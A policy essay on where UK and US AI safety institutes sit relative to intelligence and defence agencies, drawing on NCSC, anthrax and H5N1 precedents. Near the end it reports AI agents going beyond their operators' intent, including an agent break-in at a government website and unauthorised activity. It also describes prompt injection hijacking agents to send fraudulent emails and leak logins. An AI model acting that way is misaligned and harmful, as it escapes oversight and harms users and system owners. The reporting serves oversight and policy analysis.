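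The NSA's secrecy can't explain all of this harm. Microsoft's patch had been available for about two months before the attack, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent trusts urgent warnings to install it. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Earlier disclosure would have given hospitals more time, but some might still not have used it.

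### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 2018 the US gave much of the public-facing work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body within the Department of Homeland Security. CISA warns companies about threats and can order civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws. It doesn't spy abroad, so it has no use for unfixed flaws, but it depends on the NSA and others for secret information, as Levy predicted a separate NCSC would. Being civilian didn't keep CISA out of politics. In November 2020 President Trump dismissed its first director, Chris Krebs, who had contradicted the president's claims of election fraud. Britain and the US differ in too many other ways for their records of attacks to show which arrangement works better.

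The UK government put the NCSC inside GCHQ largely because GCHQ already employed the experts. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, because much of the expertise on how models behave is in the companies that build them, in universities and in AISI itself. Intelligence agencies can add a great deal on cyber-attacks and on what hostile states are planning, but they have no comparable secret knowledge about why a model might deceive its operators. This favours an arrangement like the present one, in which AISI works with the NCSC without belonging to it.

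Trust probably matters more for AI, because the institutes need companies to hand over unreleased models voluntarily. Huawei had a commercial reason to let cleared testers see its code, since it wanted to keep selling to British operators, but an American AI company can sell in Britain without AISI's approval. Such a company could stop cooperating if it suspected that a spy agency would use the tests to collect ways of breaking its models. Dual_EC_DRBG suggests that suspicion alone can do damage. Felten argued that even if the NSA had been innocent, the appearance of a trapdoor would have put people off the standard.

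AI testing creates almost the same conflict of roles. A tester who finds a way past a model's safeguards can report it to the developer or keep it for spying on the model's users. A model that is good at finding software flaws also raises the older problem, because an agency might want to keep those flaws secret. The NSA's role in assessing AI models is therefore a reason for clear rules on disclosure. The two governments published their equities processes in 2017 and 2018 for flaws in technology generally, before anyone had to apply them to frontier models.

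The comparison is weakest on remedies and evidence. A software maker can usually repair a flaw once it knows about it, but no one can recall a dangerous open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. Huawei's testers could read source code that engineers had written, while AI testers mostly have to judge a model by its behaviour. If they fail to bring out a dangerous ability, that doesn't prove the model lacks it. The NCSC could also learn from real attacks, about 600 major incidents in its first year, and measure whether its defences worked. The institutes have no such record for catastrophic loss of control.

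## Choosing a home for the work: what biodefense shows

The recasting of AI risk as national security work in 2025 has a closer precedent in biology than in cybersecurity. Around the turn of the century, the US began to treat the study of infectious disease, a civilian science, as national security work, but left much of that work in a civilian agency. The change began before any attack. Clarke (1999), writing from the White House in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, noted that the Department of Health and Human Services was part of the "national security apparatus" for the first time. President Clinton had launched the first national defence programme against biological weapons a year earlier. Iraq appeared to be hiding a weapons programme, and a Japanese cult had tried and failed to use biological weapons against Americans.

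### The anthrax letters and the Army laboratory

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and to two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI traced the letters to one of the government's own biodefense laboratories. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* (2010) named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, as the sole attacker. Ivins had died in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing their case, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) includes a section on his elimination as a suspect.

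The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, to review the science. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The letters contained the Ames strain, which the Army institute had shared with laboratories around the world. Investigators had tested samples from those laboratories for four genetic variants found in the letters, which led them to a flask that the Army institute had kept since 1997. The council agreed that the spores could have descended from the flask, but found the link "not as conclusive" as the Justice Department had stated. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored.

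The U.S. Department of Justice replied in *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* that the case had always rested on the whole investigation and that science alone rarely solves a crime. The council did not examine the interviews, emails and other police evidence, and it offered no view on anyone's guilt. Its doubts weaken one part of the case against Ivins but do not clear him.

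The review also shows how hard it was to investigate the laboratories from outside. The FBI depended on them to supply samples for comparison, and its instructions were too loose to ensure that they all prepared them the same way. Ivins himself submitted a sample that was later disputed. Secrecy also limited the reviewers, who heard only at the end of their study about tests at an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Those tests had found inconsistent traces of the strain's DNA. The National Research Council wanted scientists to review all the data, including the classified documents.

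### The money and what it displaced

Congress and the Bush administration responded to the attacks by raising federal spending on civilian biodefense from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005, according to an estimate by Ari Schuler, an analyst at the University of Pittsburgh. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table gives NIAID's own figures for its budget and research project grants. For 2005, the budget figure is the appropriation and the number of grants is an estimate.

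| Fiscal year | Biodefense budget ($m) | Other budget ($m) | Biodefense grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, organised by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University and signed by 758 microbiologists who had received or reviewed NIH grants. The signatories compared NIAID's grants from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded since 2001. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents had risen from 33 to 497. Grants on model microbes, used to study basic biology, had fallen by 41 per cent, from 490 to 289, and grants on other disease-causing microbes by 27 per cent, from 627 to 457. The signatories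 called this "a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research". Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 of NIH's own scientists joined the criticism and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

NIAID replied within two weeks, in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), that the biodefense money was new and had displaced nothing. It also objected that the signatories had counted grants from only four review panels, while between 21 and 30 panels handled work on how bacteria function. They had searched a database of abstracts, where the word "plague" appears even for projects that don't study it. They had also compared a five-year period with one of four years and four months.

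The last objection is correct but explains only part of the fall. Even if the later grants had continued at the same rate for a full five years, grants on model microbes would have dropped by about 32 per cent and grants on other disease-causing microbes by about 16 per cent. The choice of panels is a more serious weakness. NIAID showed that total grants on bacterial physiology had risen, although its chart did not separate biodefense projects from the rest.

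Both sides may have been right, because they measured different things. NIAID's budget outside biodefense grew by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as NIH as a whole. Biodefense money also paid for work on common infections, and helped research on *Salmonella* more than triple between 2000 and 2004. But the signatories were worried mainly about basic research on harmless model microbes, which NIAID's tables don't list separately, and which could shrink even while the total budget outside biodefense grew. The number of grants outside biodefense also fell by nearly 6 per cent from 2003 to 2005. NIAID blamed the rising cost of each grant, combined with slower growth in its total budget.

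The institute's best argument was that the administration had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion a year on biodefense, and that the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have received the money if NIH had not. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports that Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said other departments would have spent it on similar work without NIH's scientists and its usual grant review. Fauci was not neutral, since his institute received the money, but nobody in the dispute showed that it would otherwise have gone to basic microbiology.

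The UK divides the work more sharply. At Porton Down in Wiltshire, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory studies how to protect against chemical and biological weapons, while a separate civil laboratory nearby works on dangerous infections for the public health service. The division dates from 1979, when the government moved Porton's microbiological research establishment from the defence ministry to the health service. After the Salisbury nerve agent attack of 2018, defence scientists identified the poison and the public health agency advised residents. This arrangement makes it clearer which ministry pays for what. But it is weak evidence that separation protects ordinary research, because Britain had no anthrax attack and so no comparable surge in funding to divide.

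### The inspection treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that members comply. From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. On 25 July 2001, before the anthrax letters, the US told the others it could not support the text "even with changes".

The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave several reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). His main technical argument was that inspections suit chemical weapons better than biological ones. A chemical weapons programme needs certain ingredients made in a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can list and visit every plant. Almost any biological facility of some size could be turned to weapons work, and the US alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would therefore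 see a nearly random sample of a nearly random sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. Mahley also feared for companies' trade secrets, expected trouble getting the protocol ratified in the US Senate and objected that some countries wanted to use it to abolish export controls.

One of Mahley's reasons for the rejection was biodefense. The US had the largest biodefense programme of any country at the talks, so he thought it had the most to lose from inspection. He argued that declarations complete enough to cover all biodefense work would make the risk to secret information "truly unbearable". A government with a large secret programme has a motive to resist inspections, even though they would also help it catch other countries cheating. But Mahley's technical objection would have applied even without such a programme, so biodefense alone doesn't explain the rejection.

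No other country at the talks rejected the protocol, according to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The delegations could not agree on a final report because they disagreed over whether to blame the US. Americans were divided too. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons for Clinton's National Security Council, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. James Leonard, a former disarmament ambassador, had told a House subcommittee two weeks before the rejection that completing the protocol would enhance American security despite its flaws, according to the official text of Mahley's testimony to the same hearing, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

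On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefense projects that came close to the convention's limits. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a modified type of anthrax that Russian scientists had described. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Other governments had no way to check, and the US government would probably not have accepted the same explanation from a rival. Mahley did not mention these projects in his speech, so whether they influenced the decision is unknown, but the declarations he opposed might have exposed them.

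### The dispute over two bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them.

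The government had set up this board of outside experts after the anthrax attacks. Its members held security clearances, but Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication. Journals could ignore such requests, and in 2005 another journal published a paper on contamination of the milk supply after the health department had asked it not to.

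In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed this on as a "non-binding" recommendation, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The journals and researchers accepted it, but *Science* insisted that the government first produce a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

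The government couldn't make such a plan work. In *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and that no agency would take the job on. Twenty-two scientists and officials called for full publication at the end of a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012. The US then asked the board to consider revised versions of both papers and gave its members a classified briefing.

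This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, but only after further scientific revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, while its benefits would take longer to arrive. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained that the agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration", CTV News reported.

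The health secretary and NIH's director accepted the new advice in April. The Dutch government was meanwhile using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted a licence. The board's majority gave scientific reasons for changing its mind and Berns gave a practical one, and both probably mattered. A civilian funder could not easily keep a finished, unclassified paper secret, especially when foreign scientists had done half the work.

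The White House therefore moved the decision to an earlier stage. Under a policy issued in March 2012, funding agencies had to screen projects on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and could ask for cuts to a paper, classify the research or stop paying for it. The screening probably did not burden most scientists, since a first check flagged 2.9 and 1.6 per cent of research projects in two surveys cited by Holtcamp. The policy's weakness was its limited coverage, and Epstein notes that even the 2024 version of the rules applied only to government-funded research.

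### What biodefense gained, and how far AI will follow

US funding for civilian biodefense lasted. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that by 2014 the US had invested about $79 billion since 2001 and had added 11 new medical products to its emergency stockpile through Project BioShield, a programme for buying drugs and vaccines. The article also calls the programme's success a matter of "considerable debate". Some of the benefit reached ordinary patients. BARDA, the federal agency that pays companies to develop such drugs and vaccines, awarded $959 million for antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*.

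Presidents Bush and Obama and both parties in Congress supported these programmes, according to *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017). Everyday public health benefited less. State and local laboratories hired staff and bought equipment after 2001, but *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes only a "brief surge" in their spending.

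The AI institutes should not expect similar sums just because governments now call their work security. In 1999 Clarke described the health department as part of the security apparatus, but NIAID's biodefense budget was still only $42 million in 2001. It passed $1 billion in 2003, after people had died. AISI's budget likewise rose after serious incidents, not after the renaming. An AI-assisted attack with many victims would probably raise either institute's budget far more than a new name would.

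The risk that security work will displace other research is greater for AI than it was for microbiology. NIH's budget was growing quickly when the biodefense money arrived, so NIAID could expand biodefense and other research at the same time. The AI institutes had little such growth after they were renamed, so any new security task had to take staff or computing time from something else. The institutes also have no close equivalent of a vaccine stockpile, because they can find a fault in a model but must rely on its developer to fix it.

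Mahley's technical argument against inspections is weaker for frontier AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and training them takes very large data centres. His argument about secrecy could become stronger as armed forces and intelligence agencies come to rely on those models. The anthrax case raises a more immediate concern about misuse by insiders. Staff at AISI and CAISI work with unreleased models and collect ways to get past the models' safeguards. If one of them misused this material, the government would have to investigate its own testers with help from the few people who understand the evidence.

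## Working with defence, intelligence and the Home Office in the UK

AISI depends partly on military scientists, intelligence agencies and the police to judge whether a model's dangerous advice would work and who might follow it. When the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025, it listed four partners: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), the NCSC and the Home Office.

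AISI already had ties to the national security community. Its launch announcement of November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, mentions an external advisory board with members from national security. In February 2025 Hogarth described the partnership with that community as "deepening", which implies that it already existed. The government called only one of the four arrangements new, a criminal misuse team that AISI would run with the Home Office.

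### Defence and intelligence partners

DSTL, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, runs the defence laboratory at Porton Down, so it has the expertise to check a model's answers about chemistry. The government said in a press release that AISI would work with DSTL to assess the risks of frontier AI. Kyle (2025) repeated the plan to Parliament, but neither statement gave a budget, a list of projects or a rule about who decides what to publish. Work on chemical weapons would mostly be secret, so publications are a poor measure of how much the two bodies do together.

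Outsiders also can't tell whether AISI helps the armed forces choose AI systems for their own use. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, raised this concern in response to the announcement. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the DSTL partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models have security weaknesses, and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these dangers, but feared that superficial checks would clear military systems before they were ready. She wanted independent tests, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

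Khlaaf was right that one kind of test can't replace another. AISI might find that a model gives a novice little help with anthrax, even though the model is too unreliable to sort intelligence reports or pick out targets. A ministry eager to buy the model could cite that finding as if it showed the model was reliable. Her concern about industry also had some basis. The press release that renamed AISI also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A separate government unit handled the agreement, but the deal made the government a possible customer of a company whose models AISI tests.

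In the announcement that Khlaaf was criticising, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change" and that it would protect citizens from people who use AI against them. This is the closest thing to a government answer to Khlaaf, though it came before her criticism. It describes defence against misuse rather than the approval of military systems, which is some evidence against her reading. But Kyle did not rule out a role for AISI in military adoption or address her demand for independence from industry.

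LASR is slightly older than the recast. The cabinet minister Pat McFadden announced it in November 2024 at a NATO conference in London, with £8.2 million in funding, according to Sigmalive's *Ερευνητικό εργαστήριο για ασφάλειας για ΑΙ απέναντι σε Ρώσους χάκερς*. It was set up to monitor new threats from AI, and McFadden was warning at the time that Russia might attack the electricity network. It would work with GCHQ and other parts of government, and ministers hoped companies would contribute. The recast may have brought AISI closer to LASR. Kyle said the two would work together but described no joint project.

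AISI's work with the NCSC, GCHQ's public cybersecurity arm, is easier to see. In July 2026, Transformer cited the partnership as an example of AISI's influence across government. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes AISI as working with the national security agencies to identify and prepare for emerging threats. In October, AISI and the NCSC were among four bodies that jointly issued the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These sources don't show what GCHQ learns from AISI's tests, or whether it ever asks AISI to keep a weakness secret.

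### The criminal misuse team

The Home Office is responsible for policing, borders and domestic security. Its joint team with AISI has a broad remit to research crime and security issues that could harm British citizens. The government named fraud and child sexual abuse as crimes that AISI would study. The team's most specific task was to look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month ministers had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this.

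Such tools don't have to be frontier models. An offender can download an image generator, train it further on illegal pictures and run it on a home computer, where no company can refuse the request or see the result. The refusals and filters that AISI tests in commercial chatbots don't prevent this. Developers have to act before release, for example by keeping abuse images out of training data or making models harder to retrain. Researchers can't ask a model for such an image without legal protection, because making one is a crime in Britain.

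Fraud raises a similar issue, since cheap older models can write convincing messages and imitate voices. The criminal misuse team therefore widened AISI's work somewhat beyond the most capable models, while ministers were promising that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever". The work still makes sense for the Home Office, because these crimes already have many victims and AISI has technical staff that an ordinary policy team lacks.

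Neither the press release nor Kyle's statement gives the team's size, leader or budget, and neither commits the team to publishing its work. Some secrecy would be reasonable, since a detailed paper on how offenders avoid detection would help other offenders. But the team would still need to share its advice with the developers and banks that could act on it. The best evidence of success would be a developer cleaning up its training data, or a bank changing its fraud checks, because of the team's work.

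### AISI's leaders and their links to government

According to the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team*, Oliver Ilott was its director and Jade Leung its chief technology officer in March 2025. Both positions changed within six months. In August Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She divided her time between this role and her job at AISI, and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

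In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Ilott as interim director. AISI confirmed the appointment in October after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, lists experience running an AI research laboratory and leading the response to major terrorist incidents.

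Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted Beaumont's appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. His background probably made it easier to work with the intelligence agencies, but he didn't turn AISI into a secret body. The Indian Express reported that in April 2026 the institute published its findings on Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, six days after the company announced it. AISI's publications don't show whether its secret work grew under him.

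Leung's two jobs gave AISI's technical staff a direct route to the prime minister, but also created a possible conflict of interest, because the adviser was supposed to help Britain both profit from AI and prepare for its dangers. When Leung stepped down, Narayan credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). There is no sign that this work influenced AISI's tests, but a separate adviser would remove the possible conflict.

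AISI named Henry de Zoete director in August 2026, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN (2026). De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and long-term government adviser who helped set up AISI. Nate Burnikell joined the top team as chief strategy officer. He had been head of safety at AISI's predecessor and later ran its research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. AISI's website calls both men "Directors" in its introduction to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), so they appear to share the leadership.

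The AI Security Institute's advertisement for a director included responsibility for its dealings with the national security community. De Zoete therefore has that responsibility as part of his job, although he did not come from an intelligence agency. This arrangement is more durable than relying on one person's contacts at GCHQ.

Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new team in the prime minister's office that directs the government's AI strategy. Ilott runs the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Two former AISI leaders are therefore close to the prime minister, although the taskforce must also promote AI for economic growth.

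### The plans of October 2026

On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. They included incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as some reported by AISI, which was to help the government respond but had trouble controlling an agent of its own.

Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had already warned in *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for when something unexpected happens.

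Narayan announced on 12 October that the government would develop such plans. AISI, the NCSC and DCMS would work out how to contain incidents involving agents and support the people affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine and Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). The government's reason was that a serious incident could develop too fast and spread too far for existing emergency arrangements, as Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* explains.

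To contain an agent, responders would have to find out whose it is, get the developer or cloud company to stop it, cancel any passwords or access it has obtained, and check other computers for copies. The NCSC knows how to deal with intrusions, and AISI knows how models behave when someone tries to restrict them, but neither can begin until someone reports the problem. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the head of a security company as saying that an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website went undetected or undisclosed for months. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Ministers are considering amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add a reporting duty.

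The government also plans to make more use of frontier models to find flaws in its own systems before attackers do. The security minister Dan Jarvis, the cyber minister Baroness Lloyd and Narayan will lead this work. Officials had already tried this by June, when Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the models were finding vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

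Ministers and officials have given three sets of figures for these efforts:

| Activity | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Two pilots using frontier AI on government systems | More than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities found and fixed |
| Hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre | More than 400 software flaws found with frontier AI and later patched |
| Central vulnerability-monitoring service | Average or typical repair time not specified, but time to fix weaknesses cut from 50 days to eight |

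The first figure comes from the government's announcement, as reported in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the other two come from Infosecurity Magazine. Adding the first two might count some flaws twice, because the hackathons may have been part of the pilots. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws were serious, or how many an ordinary scanning program would have found. Narayan said that the monitoring service had "helped" to reduce repair times, so the reduction can't all be attributed to frontier AI. Even so, attackers have far less time to exploit a flaw that is repaired in eight days instead of 50.

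The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came six weeks later. The department detected it on the night of 26 November and continued to pay pensions and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre helped investigate. Neither that report nor IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* mentions AISI taking part in the response.

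The attack was not a clear test of the October plan. Burnham suspected that the attackers had used AI tools, which is a different problem from an agent escaping its operator's control. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC found these attacks exploited known weaknesses, and that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports the effort to find and repair flaws quickly, even if agents never escape in large numbers.

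Downing Street said on 1 December that the Budget had provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham had ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, it said, and a National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. Downing Street did not break down the £500 million, so AISI's share is unclear. It also did not mention the procedures for containing agents that Narayan had promised seven weeks earlier.

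### A civil institute or a unit inside an agency

The government could still move AISI's work into an intelligence agency, as it did with public cybersecurity in 2016. A unit inside GCHQ would have access to more of the agencies' secrets, as the NCSC does, and would be easier to command in an emergency. Under the October plan, AISI, the NCSC and DCMS answer to different ministers and might have only hours to agree on what to do.

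A civil institute can hire more widely than an intelligence agency. Xander Davies, an American, leads the AISI team that tries to break through models' safeguards, according to The Indian Express. GCHQ could not easily have hired him, because it normally employs only British citizens. AISI, which has about 100 staff, gets some of the benefits of an agency by bringing in people from the intelligence services, but they may go back, as Beaumont did after about a year.

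The civil institute still looks like the better choice for testing, because it can recruit foreign researchers and publish more freely. But the NCSC already responds to attacks on British networks, so it makes sense for it to lead the emergency response when an AI agent breaks into one, with AISI advising on the model. The government can arrange that without moving AISI.

If Khlaaf's fears about the defence partnership came true, ministers might cite AISI's tests to justify buying military systems, or AISI might spend more of its time on systems built for the armed forces. AISI could let Parliament check this by publishing the share of staff time spent on defence work, without describing the work.

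It would be harder to discover that AISI was holding back findings at an agency's request. Davies says his team shares its results with the companies, which then try to fix the problems. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered. AISI clearly passes on important findings, but these documents can't show that it passes on all of them. If a developer learned that GCHQ had bypassed its safeguards using a method AISI already knew about, that would be a stronger warning sign.

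At least four of the six people on AISI's leadership page in March 2025 had left their posts by October 2026, but such departures are hard to interpret. Ilott and Leung took other government roles. By March 2026 AISI was describing two senior scientists, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, as former staff, without giving reasons. Hogarth has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random, according to Raconteur, and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office could have that effect. Companies can also pay researchers much more. Departures would be evidence against the security partnerships if the people leaving said they left because of secrecy or military work.

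## Dividing the testing between civilian and security agencies in the US

The US brought its security agencies into AI testing before it renamed its institute. On 20 November 2024, in the last months of the Biden administration, the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce and took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members:

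- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department, with ten of its laboratories
- the Homeland Security Department, with CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

AI specialists can get a model to answer questions about nuclear weapons, but they need weapons scientists, such as those at the Energy Department's laboratories, to judge whether the answers would work. Members of TRAINS lend their experts and equipment, develop new tests and attack models together to find weaknesses. Their subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

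By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST doesn't name the newer ones. The taskforce had survived a change of president and grown, and a civilian body still chaired it. The Trump administration inherited this part of the security work from the Biden administration, whose commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called safe AI a "public safety and national security imperative" when she announced the taskforce.

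### The agreements of May 2026

NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

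CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models not yet released to the public. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need these versions to measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a criminal may later find a way around the refusal. They also need the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards hold.

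The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can join evaluations, and they regularly send CAISI feedback through TRAINS, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A company could therefore deal with one civilian centre, while the NSA and the nuclear laboratories worked through that centre.

White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement offline while they finished an executive order on AI and security, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Removing the announcement did not cancel the agreements, and CAISI kept evaluating models internally, but the White House had stopped it from publicizing the role the agreements gave it.

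### Judging Chinese models

The recast gave CAISI the substantial new task of assessing foreign rivals' AI systems. CAISI can do most of this work without any company's consent, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and it can run them on servers it rents.

CAISI published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic through 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

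| Measure | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | Best model well behind | Best model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Compliance with openly malicious requests, using a common trick to get past refusals | 94% (most secure model) | 8% |
| Risk that an agent obeys planted malicious instructions | 12 times the US rate (most secure model) | Baseline |
| Repetition of misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times the US rate | Baseline |
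| Cost for similar performance | Baseline (best model) | 35% lower on average for one model |

Planted instructions are a particular problem for agents. For example, an attacker can hide a command in an email, and an agent that reads the email may carry out the command. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and gave away users' login details.

Later evaluations put more weight on how far Chinese models lag behind. CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

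*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, weighting each subject area equally. It then finds the American model of similar ability and checks when it was released.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it lagged the frontier by about eight months. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving any task.

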